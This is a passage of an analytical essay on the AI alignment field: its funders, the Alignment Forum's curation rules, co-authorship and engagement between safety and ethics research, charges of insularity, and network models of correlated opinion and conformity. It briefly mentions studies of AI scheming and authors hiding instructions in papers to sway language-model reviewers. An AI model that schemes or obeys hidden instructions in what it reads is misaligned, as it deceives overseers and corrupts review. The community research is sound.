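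Coefficient's grantmakers don't necessarily choose grants in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, even junior grantmakers form their own views and largely choose what to recommend, though senior staff usually have to approve their recommendations. Coefficient can therefore support projects based on conflicting ideas, but all of them must be acceptable to the same senior staff and the same main donor.

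Many researchers don't depend on philanthropy. The three labs, the AI Security Institute and the start-up Goodfire employ 27% of the people on McAleese's list, or 43% if the labs are three times as large as he thought. Some university groups have public or corporate funding. Only about 5% of the conference safety papers credit Coefficient under its old name. Coefficient's influence is probably strongest among the nonprofits and fellowships.

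### New sources of money

Governments are becoming an alternative source of funding. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post listed the AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, as grantmakers, though the bulletin covers neither. In the United States, Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic work and gave 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025.

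Much larger sums may come from the AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team that will spend the foundation's AI safety money. The foundation has also appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later led AI safety work at a US government institute. His appointment is an example of how a small group of people moves between the organisations that do, fund and oversee this work.

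Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. Five per cent of the lower figure would be $1.85 billion, more than all 11 funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's share would then fall sharply, but many of the new donors would owe their wealth to the companies whose models safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

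## How the Alignment Forum and co-authorship link researchers

Alignment researchers at rival companies, nonprofits and universities read and judge one another's work on the Alignment Forum, a curated website, and many also write papers together. Both links spread ideas between employers, but the data on them are incomplete. The Forum's rules are public, but the last published estimate of its membership is from 2021. The main co-authorship study measures how far safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers and provides little information on how closely safety researchers are connected to one another.

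### How the Forum selects what its readers see

The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in rationality and AI, built the Alignment Forum and still runs it. They announced a test version in July 2018 and launched the site that October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) The team thought a journal or conference might have served the field best in earlier decades, but they preferred a forum because it allows immediate publication and lets many readers rate work, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) treats as a form of peer review.

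Every post or comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but material from LessWrong reaches the Forum only when a Forum member promotes it. Members can also post without review. There were about 50 to 100 members in August 2021, and the FAQ predicted slow growth. No newer figure appears to be public. If all the members worked on technical safety, they equalled roughly a fifth to a third of the 277 technical FTEs that McAleese counted a year later. If their number has hardly changed, they are now 5 to 10% of a field of around 1,000.

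People are usually invited to join the Alignment Forum only after several existing members are excited about their work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Non-members can submit posts, which moderators accept or reject within three days, giving at least a one-sentence reason for a rejection. In the meantime, the submission appears on LessWrong, and its reception there helps the moderators decide. They take it as a good sign if several Forum members are already discussing the post.

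Readers vote on posts, and those with higher scores, called karma, are easier to find. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate scores. LessWrong shows a combined total with the Forum score beside it, while the Forum shows only its own. A post can therefore be popular with LessWrong's general readership but rank low among alignment researchers.

Under these rules, a post that a few members happen to notice on LessWrong is more likely to reach the Forum, where more members can see it and vote for it. An equally good post on a subject that no member follows may go unnoticed. The moderators accept that some good work will stay off the Forum because they want researchers to trust that everything on it is worth reading.

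One author complained that posts seemed to be promoted haphazardly. Visitors to the author's Forum profile saw only the promoted posts and could draw the wrong conclusions about their other alignment work.

The Forum's subject matter is also narrow by design. In a survey of 34 early users, the average respondent wanted new alignment theory more than once every week or two, but technical ideas with no clear link to alignment only once every few months. This is reasonable for a specialist site, but it means a useful method from another part of computer science will reach Forum readers mainly if someone has already explained why it matters for alignment.

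The membership rules have caused some resentment. In the discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability said they had applied twice in 2020 and never heard back. The student later co-wrote a Forum post with a member but could not reply to comments on it. A moderator explained there that members are more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the Forum are not members. The 2021 rules fixed part of the problem by letting anyone whose post reaches the Forum join the discussion of it. But members still choose which other people's work their colleagues see, and they have a large say in who becomes a member.

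The FAQ has also directly shaped some newcomers' first picture of the field. It recommended four series of posts as an introduction, by researchers then or previously at MIRI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 began with a series on agent foundations because it was listed first, found it a confusing introduction, and for some time did not know that there was anything else important to read. Another reader pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. A member of the site's team agreed that it needed updating, but the few people who wrote it had no time to revise it.

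An independent board that includes representatives of major alignment organisations oversees important decisions about the Forum. Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs both sites, depends on donations and spent about $3.1 million net on all its activities in 2025.

### A few authors write much of the theory

The best count of Forum posts is more than four years old. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Forum posts and 707 alignment preprints, and found that output had risen from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Some of that growth reflects the Forum's opening in 2018, which gave researchers a place to publish short notes they might previously have sent to colleagues or kept to themselves.

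The preprint data have a different weakness, because the count of recent papers depends on a classifier that was only moderately accurate. Kirchner and colleagues started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand, and the number of preprints seemed to drop sharply after 2019. They suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained the classifier to find more. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment papers merely cite, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. With its additions, preprints grew about as fast as Forum posts.

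Most authors had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60 each. Output was most uneven in the most theoretical part of the field, which Kirchner and colleagues called alignment foundations. Its five most prolific authors have 444 authorship credits among its 988 articles. Articles they wrote together are counted more than once, so the five account for at most 45% of the articles. Among the 593 articles about aligning systems such as language models, the top five authors have 75 credits, so they account for at most 13%.

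A newcomer to alignment theory in 2022 would therefore have read mostly the same few people, while someone interested in language models would have read many more authors. But the number of posts is an imperfect measure of influence, because some Forum authors publish many short notes, and one widely read post can matter more than 50 of them.

Theory appeared mostly on the Forum and experimental work mostly as preprints. This helps explain why agent foundations, which has almost vanished from the conference data, can still seem prominent to Forum readers. In a 2022 survey of 22 alignment researchers, about half named the Forum as their main place to publish. Nobody seems to have repeated either the survey or the count of posts, so the Forum's current share of alignment research is unknown. It has probably fallen, because much of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the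 core organisations.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, published a study of how people concerned about AI's long-term dangers form what they call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that three once separate groups have merged into one: effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the distant future) and people who study threats to humanity's survival.

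Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that keep this community together:

- *Community-building online*, through web forums and career advice. These bring people in and direct them towards particular jobs.
- *Forecasting*. Estimates of when very capable AI will arrive affect which problems seem urgent, so people who accept the same forecast will often choose similar projects.
- *Safety research*. Papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical questions, and the forums circulate them.
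- *Prize competitions*. A funder can announce a question, pay for the best answers and so draw newcomers to a subject it already considers important.

Their central claim is that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety papers through the forums. The student meets new people at each stage, but they have probably read the same books and arguments.

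This account fits much of the evidence from the fellowships, where applicants who agreed with the field's ranking of risks were more likely to impress mentors. It also suggests that removing one source of influence may change little. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent large sums on this community in 2022 and dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community still remained strong.

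The study describes these practices but doesn't measure their effects, and it deliberately excludes parallel communities. Most academic fields also have introductory courses, career advisers, prizes and shared assumptions, so without a comparison the study can't show that AI safety reinforces its members' beliefs more than, say, economics does. The community it describes is also broader than technical alignment, since it includes policy staff and forecasters.

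The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday that took a critical view of AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. That criticism also covers mainstream computer science, so on this view researchers who leave the alignment community for an ordinary department would still be subject to influences common to both.

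### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller measured a more formal link, co-authorship, across 6,442 safety and ethics papers published between 2020 and 2025. Each point in their network is a researcher, and a joint paper links two of them. Researchers with more joint papers count as closer together. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors.

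They then calculated homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group:

Homophily = links within a group / all links

The overall figure was 83.1%, compared with 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than either group's because a link between the groups counts once in the total and once against each group. The percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 crossing between the groups. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to group, roughly half of the links would have crossed.

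Co-authorship between the two groups is therefore much rarer than chance would predict, but Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates how rare it is. They classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers, so a joint paper pushes its co-authors towards the same label. For someone with only two papers in the collection, a joint paper can be half of the evidence.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against chance in two ways. They shuffled the labels among the authors, and they rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either randomized version. Neither test removes the effect of shared papers, however, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it.

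The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics paths through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
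| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

When they shuffled the labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. The division between safety and ethics therefore adds only about five percentage points to the concentration. Most of it arises because a few people, such as heads of large laboratories, write papers with a great many others, so any path across the network is likely to pass through them.

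The distances between authors also suggest a moderate separation. Within five steps, a safety author can reach about a fifth fewer ethics authors than in the shuffled network. On average, paths between the two groups are only somewhat longer than paths within them. This is good evidence that the two fields collaborate less than they could, but the separation is weaker than the study's phrase "deeply insular structure" suggests.

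The study measures homophily, which describes only the links that exist, so it does not show how densely alignment researchers are linked to one another. If safety researchers worked only in hundreds of isolated pairs, their homophily would be 100% but the field would hardly be connected. No one appears to have measured the field's density, which would require defining a group of alignment researchers and then finding what share of all possible pairs have worked together, or how many steps separate a typical pair.

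The collection would be poorly suited to that purpose anyway, because its safety category is so broad and it contains only conference papers. Kirchner and colleagues found that Forum posts usually have one author or a small team, so a co-authorship network would miss many people who comment on each other's drafts every week. It would also miss links through a shared mentor or funder.

### How often the two fields discuss each other

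Researchers can read and answer one another without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers themselves discuss. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score 3,555 ethics and safety papers (19 of them without the full text) on two scales from 1 to 4. The first measured how far a paper engages with the other field's positions, and the second how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Of the papers they analysed, 95.4% scored low on both scales, a category they called disengagement.

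The scores don't separate refusal to engage with the other field from irrelevance, although the category's name suggests refusal. Fairness in hiring, for example, may be irrelevant to a paper on a new way to find features inside a language model. A paper that mentions the other field only in its introduction also counts as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare these fields with another neighbouring pair, such as computer vision and language processing, so it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusually high.

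They checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed outside the disengaged category. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not independent checks. Moderate errors would hardly affect the conclusion that deep engagement is rare, but they could easily change the numbers in the smaller categories.

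| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject the other field's framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Place both fields' concerns side by side without much engagement | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Combine the two fields' concerns and engage with both | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety, and are more likely to combine the two fields' concerns. Ethics papers are over four times as likely to reject the other side's framing, for instance by arguing that fears about future threats distract from harms that AI already causes. These results count against the view that safety is the more closed field. However, most references in both directions are brief, and a passing citation does little to show that its author has considered the other field's arguments.

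The two fields overlap most often on human values. Some papers use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to study whose preferences it should follow. Others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. The fields overlap much less on technical subjects, and none of the 59 papers that genuinely combine them deals with robustness against attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that fields working in parallel like this may reinvent each other's ideas without citing them.

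### The charge of insularity

According to Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that this kind of reinvention already happens in interpretability, where newcomers pay too little attention to mainstream academic venues and so "rediscover" existing methods. The complaint is plausible, given the overlap with older work on explainable AI. But nobody appears to have counted how often this happens, and researchers in large academic fields overlook earlier work too.

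A more serious worry is that a close group will misread its own evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language half a century ago. They think scientists who wanted to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior, and that people who fear rogue AI may do the same with models. They add that most of the scheming papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in one tight-knit community. They want stricter standards of evidence because they take the risk seriously.

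Personal ties make strict standards harder to apply. According to Transformer, most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Someone who evaluates a company's model may therefore know the people who built it. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Familiarity also affects hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said choosing someone he knew was much easier than assessing a stranger.

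Outside review is the usual remedy, but many alignment researchers avoid it. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia usually gave him three reasons for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

Being too busy is the easiest of these to defend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Results about a particular model may be out of date by then. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable within two years may also see better uses for their time than polishing a paper.

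Defenders of the Forum can add that conference review is often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have a chatbot do the review. The conference ICML has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable review from a language model. On LessWrong and the Forum, a researcher can quickly get detailed criticism from people who know the subject, and readers can see the objections, which usually stay private at a conference.

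These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't justify skipping outside review. A researcher can post a preprint and then submit it to a conference, as most people in machine learning do. The argument for speed is also weak for theoretical results, which new models don't make obsolete. And if researchers only want to talk to colleagues, nobody in the conversation is likely to question their shared assumptions. Open debate on the Forum has the same limitation, because people who reject the field's starting points seldom join in, and Forum members decide which outside contributions to promote.

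Such people stay away partly because of LessWrong's reputation, according to Krueger. He wrote that the site has historically endorsed some poorly supported claims about how AI systems will reason, and that established academics who see them may conclude that its users are confident about things they don't understand. A good alignment paper published there can suffer from that reputation.

The criticism applies most to Forum posts, lab reports and evaluations that never go to a conference, which include some of the work most directly concerned with severe risks. It applies much less to the wider field, whose conference papers have all passed outside review.

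A new journal is trying to combine outside review with the speed of a forum. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel, the journal's managing editors, wrote that online forums avoid the delays of journals but usually give up "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They added that forum readers may follow trends and leave other work unreviewed. The journal pays its reviewers, and its editors hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. *An alignment journal features and policies* describes how a reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper, including its strengths and weaknesses, partly to help funders and researchers in other fields judge the work.

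The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. Its senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford as well as Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, so its reviewers may come from a wider circle than the Forum's members. But papers must already be available as preprints under their authors' names, so reviewers can easily find out whether they are judging a friend's work. Some of the journal's early money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports many of the organisations whose researchers might submit.

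One reader of the first announcement thought its language assumed the outlook of LessWrong and might put off academics. A member of the journal's team replied that they had not been aiming at LessWrong in particular ("it's just how we tend to talk") and promised more conventional wording.

The journal will initially help theorists more than experimenters. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, and they welcome failed approaches and refutations of published results. They will normally decline, without review, an interpretability paper that reports findings about a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They will do the same with most evaluations that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. Researchers who do that kind of work, including many at the labs and evaluation groups, will still have to choose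 between submitting to a slow conference and relying on the judgement of people they already know.

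## Why a shared influence counts for more in a small, linked group

When researchers rely on the judgement of people they already know, it matters where those people got their views. Agreement among ten colleagues is strong evidence if each reached the conclusion separately, but it is little stronger than one mentor's word if all ten learned it from that mentor. Simple mathematical models can show how much a shared influence harms a group, and when the group's size and links increase the harm. Because the people in these models follow fixed rules, the models can show that a mechanism is possible, but measuring its strength in a real field requires data.

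### Correlated errors

Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a method of supervising AI will still work on much more capable models. Their errors are equally large on average, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average from a smaller number of fully independent people, the effective number of opinions:

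Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each person's error has variance v and the errors are independent, averaging n people's guesses reduces the variance to v/n, because high and low guesses cancel out. Errors with correlation r cancel less fully, so the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) defines the effective number as the count of independent people whose average would have the same variance.

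As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) has the same ceiling for equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler had already shown in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

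| Correlation r | 60 people | 600 people | 6,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 600 | 6,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 38 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If r is 0.1, 600 researchers (about as many as McAleese counted in 2025) are equivalent to about ten independent ones. If the field grew to 6,000 and the newcomers shared the influence as much as everyone else, the whole field would still be equivalent to about ten.

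Newcomers who don't share the influence make a large difference. If 600 people with independent errors joined the original 600, the plain average of all 1,200 would be worth 39 independent opinions. If 5,400 such people joined, it would be worth about 860. Anyone who knew which members were independent could improve on that average by giving them more weight. How a field recruits therefore matters more than how fast it grows. MATS mentors more often rank applicants who agree with the programme's ordering of AI risks, so the correlation may stay high.

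A correlation of 0.1 doesn't require a very strong influence. In the model used in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each person adopts an opinion leader's view with probability π and otherwise forms their own. The leader is no more or less likely to be right than anyone else. Two people's errors are connected only if both follow the leader, which happens with probability π × π, so the correlation is r = π². It reaches 0.1 when everyone follows the leader on about 32% of questions. Even if they follow the leader on only one question in ten, 6,000 people are worth fewer than 100 independent people.

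The effective number describes averages and can be badly misleading for votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives an example in which all members sometimes copy one common answer and otherwise vote independently. Suppose 600 people are each right 60% of the time and all copy the same answer on a tenth of the questions, which makes r equal to 0.1. The majority is almost always right on the other nine tenths, so it is right 96% of the time overall. The effective number is about ten, but a majority of ten independent voters would be right only about 73% of the time.

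The opinion-leader model gives a much worse result with the same correlation. When the leader is wrong, the 32% who follow are wrong too. Three fifths of the remaining 68% are right, but they make up just 41% of the whole group. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, and it is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single member. A constant influence on a third of the members can do more damage than an occasional influence on all of them. The influence of a widely read forum or a respected mentor is probably more like the constant kind.

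Correlation also makes unanimity less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. In these panels, a modest correlation makes it about 10,000 times as likely that all 14 are wrong.

Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment researchers. Measuring it would require comparing their answers with the truth on many questions, and the truth about future AI systems isn't available yet. Widespread agreement doesn't show that r is high, because people also agree when they are all correct. The formula treats each person's accuracy as fixed, but a good shared influence can improve it. Training that halves the variance of everyone's errors helps as much as doubling the effective number of opinions.

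### How a repeated influence spreads

A correlation describes how similar people's errors are without explaining how they became similar. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of one another's. A shared influence can be added as a fixed source that never changes its view. In every round, each member gives weight a to the source, weight b to outside evidence and the remaining weight to colleagues:

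New opinion = a × source + b × evidence + (1 − a − b) × colleagues' average

Opinions stop changing when the new opinion equals the colleagues' average. Putting the same value on both sides and solving for it gives:

Final opinion = (a × source + b × evidence) / (a + b)

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a method will work, but a respected source puts the chance at 80%. Members all start at 20%, and in each round they give weight 0.10 to the source and 0.05 to the evidence. Their estimate rises to 26% after one round and about 52% after ten, and it eventually settles at 60%.

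The number of members does not appear in the formula, so six people and 6,000 people settle at the same 60%. The pattern of links makes no difference either, as long as a and b are the same for every member. The result depends on the ratio of a to b. If members gave the evidence a weight of only 0.01, they would settle at about 75%, and if they gave it none, they would settle at the source's 80% however little weight the source had. Alignment researchers have little direct evidence about systems that don't exist yet, so even a weak influence could move them a long way on questions about those systems.

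The model probably exaggerates this. Its members treat the source's view as new information in every round, whereas a careful person would count it once and stop at 26%. But people who hear the same view from several colleagues may not realise that it came from one source, so their behaviour probably lies between these extremes.

A group's size starts to matter when a source can reach only a limited number of people directly. Suppose it reaches 60, about as many fellows as Neel Nanda has supervised at MATS. The others give the source itself no weight, but they hear its views through colleagues.

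| Size of field | Share reached directly | Average opinion if everyone hears everyone | Average opinion if the 60 talk only to one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 600 | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 21% | 20% |

The source brings everyone in a field of 60 to 60%, but in a field of 6,000 it barely moves the average from the 20% that the evidence supports. In a field of 600, links between members make a clear difference. If the 60 people the source reaches directly keep to themselves, they settle at 60% and the other 540 stay at 20%, so many people can still object. When everyone mixes, the average moves more than twice as far from the evidence, and every member ends up between 29% and 35%. The 60 are less extreme than if they had kept to themselves, but no separate group remains to point out the error.

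Separate groups are also valuable because their errors can cancel out. If 600 people work in four groups of 150, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups, they are worth about 38 independent opinions instead of ten. In a small field, one source can easily influence all four groups. Organisations that depend on the same funder, or hire from the same fellowship, may be less separate than they look.

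### Groups with one central voice

In DeGroot's model, the final opinion of a group with no outside source is a weighted average of its members' initial opinions, and each weight measures one person's influence. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson found that such a group gets ever closer to the truth as it grows only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, that person's mistakes still affect the group's opinion, however large the group becomes.

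The effective number of opinions here is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, the same sum used in the Herfindahl index for employers and funders. If one person has a tenth of the influence and the whole group shares the rest equally, the effective number can't exceed 100, however large the group is. If that person has a third of the influence, the limit is nine.

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) used an online experiment to test the effect of a central person. Groups of 40 strangers estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more for accurate answers. Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and could revise their own.

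In 13 of the groups, each person was linked to four others. The error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with a drop in 12 of the 13. In eight other groups, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and the average hardly changed. Becker and colleagues found that people with better answers revised them less, so their answers came to count for more. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) describes this as a mild form of centralisation, in which accurate people become influential even though everyone has the same number of links.

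Another 13 groups had a star shape, in which one randomly chosen person was linked to everyone else and the others were linked only to that person. The results depended on the central person's answer. In 30 of 57 estimates, that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. In the other 27, it was on the opposite side, and the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

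The central people in the experiment had no special ability, since accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on the next. A leading alignment researcher or grantmaker, by contrast, has usually gained influence partly through good judgement and should be right more often than a random stranger. But it is hard to tell whose judgement is good on questions about future AI because, unlike the experiment's questions, they have no known answers.

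Centralised influence can also make a group's estimate more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed this experiment and three others, with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates in all. Centralised influence tended to reduce the error when a few people had made extremely high guesses, because giving one person extra weight limits the effect of those guesses on the average. It tended to increase the error when the guesses were more evenly spread.

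Almaatouq and colleagues treated the first, independent answers as equally influential, so they had to assume that discussion always made influence more centralised. Their result is most relevant to open-ended quantities, such as the number of years until some capability arrives. Probability estimates can't be wildly high in the same way, because they stop at 100%.

### Settling too early

In these estimation tasks, people start with different information and talk about it. Scientists also decide what to test next, and their opinions affect that choice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model of this process to argue that a densely linked community may settle on the worse of two options before it has tested both properly.

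*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) explains the model with doctors who prescribe one of two pills. Pill A is known to work half the time. Pill B works slightly more often, but the doctors don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Each doctor prescribes the pill that seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If all of them come to prefer A, nobody prescribes B, so they get no new evidence about B that could correct their mistake.

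One unlucky result can be enough to turn doctors away from the better pill. Suppose that B works 55% of the time, but the doctors think 45% is also possible. One of them gives B to ten patients before anyone else has tried it, and it works for only three. A result at least this bad occurs about one time in ten. It is 2.2 times as likely if B works 45% of the time as if it works 55% of the time, so any colleague who sees it and was less than 69% confident that B was better will now choose A.

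If all the doctors see the result at once, everyone who mildly favoured B drops it. If they are linked in a ring, each hearing from only two others, most of them go on prescribing B and collect results that can correct the error. Zollman used the term "transient diversity" for the period in which a community still explores several options. Sparse links make that period last longer.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that this happens only in a narrow range of hard problems, where the two options are nearly equal, each scientist collects little data at a time, and the community is small. Small tests are more often misleading when the options are close. If pill B works 55% of the time, a test on ten patients produces more failures than successes about 26% of the time, compared with only 5% if it works 70% of the time.

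Alignment research meets some of these conditions. The problem is hard, because experiments on current AI systems give weak evidence about which approach would work on far more capable ones. But the field has hundreds of researchers, and the more people test an approach at the start, the less likely bad luck is to put them all off. The model also makes the extreme assumption that people never test an option they think is worse. In practice, a few stubborn researchers usually carry on if someone pays them. Still, an agenda that falls out of favour attracts fewer fellows and grants, and so produces fewer results that might restore its reputation.

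### Pressure to conform

Zollman's scientists care only about which option works. Real researchers also need references, jobs and grants, so they have reasons to work on what their colleagues work on. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a preference for doing the same as one's neighbours. For each option, a scientist adds up two things:

Value of an option = expected success rate + k × (neighbours who chose it − neighbours who did not)

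The number k measures how much conformity matters. Suppose a scientist knows that A works 50% of the time and B 55%, and has three neighbours who use A and one who uses B. If k is 0.1, A is worth 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and B is worth 0.55 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.35. The scientist chooses A despite knowing that B is better, and so produces no evidence about B for anyone else.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated communities of ten scientists linked at random. When conformity hardly mattered (k = 0.0005), the whole community ended up using the better option 96% of the time. When conformity mattered much more (k = 0.1), it did so only 55% of the time, little better than chance. With strong conformity, the scientists are mainly trying to match one another, and they can do that with either option.

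Conformity did more harm when communities had more options. At k = 0.5, they found the best of three options 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, both about the same as choosing at random. Without pressure to conform, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

These are strong pressures. At k = 0.1, a majority of just one neighbour outweighs B's advantage four times over, so the simulations don't show that a mild wish to fit in would ruin a field. They are more useful for showing how the links between members affect the outcome. With little conformity, fully connected communities did slightly worse than sparser ones, as Zollman had found, but Weatherall and O'Connor called the differences "relatively minor". At k = 0.1, the differences were large. Communities in a ring used the better option 87% of the time, but adding one central member linked to everyone reduced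 that to 57%, because this member had the most influence and was under the most pressure.

Conformity can also hide disagreement. At k = 1, all members took the same action in 99% of the simulations, but they all believed in it in only about 16%. An outsider who judged the community by its work would greatly overestimate how much its members agree. If alignment researchers choose projects for their career prospects, counts of papers by topic could likewise be a poor guide to what they believe is promising.

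Experiments on people support the basic assumption. In classic experiments that Weatherall and O'Connor cite, subjects publicly agreed with an obviously wrong majority about 30% of the time. In a later study, people who believed the task was important and could earn money for correct answers conformed less when the task was easy but more when it was hard. Alignment researchers work on a hard problem that they consider extremely important, so higher stakes won't necessarily make them more independent.

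Distrust causes a different failure. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor simulate scientists who give less weight to evidence from people who disagree with them. The simulated community splits into stable camps that disagree even on unrelated questions, and its beliefs generally become less accurate. A field divided into separate groups therefore benefits from their independence only if the groups still take one another's evidence seriously.

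### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Researchers can tell one another what a theory predicts, or they can say which theory they favour. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, compared the two in a simulation of an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. In the older theory, a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston and should become lighter, while in the newer one it takes up oxygen and should become heavier. The simulated scientists are "pluralist" in that each keeps both theories in mind, with a degree of support for each.

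In one simulation, 24 scientists first saw evidence that materials lose mass. The evidence then changed, so that four of them saw clearly that mass increased and the other 20 received only a faint signal of it. When everyone shared how strongly they favoured each theory, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When everyone shared only each theory's predictions, the 20 were still not almost certain after 600 rounds, and they moved more slowly than scientists who shared nothing.

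The new oxygen theory spread quickly both when every scientist was linked to every other and when one of the four informed scientists was at the centre of the network. It spread more slowly when only seven links joined the four to the rest. In a ring, support for the theory was still rising when the simulation ended.

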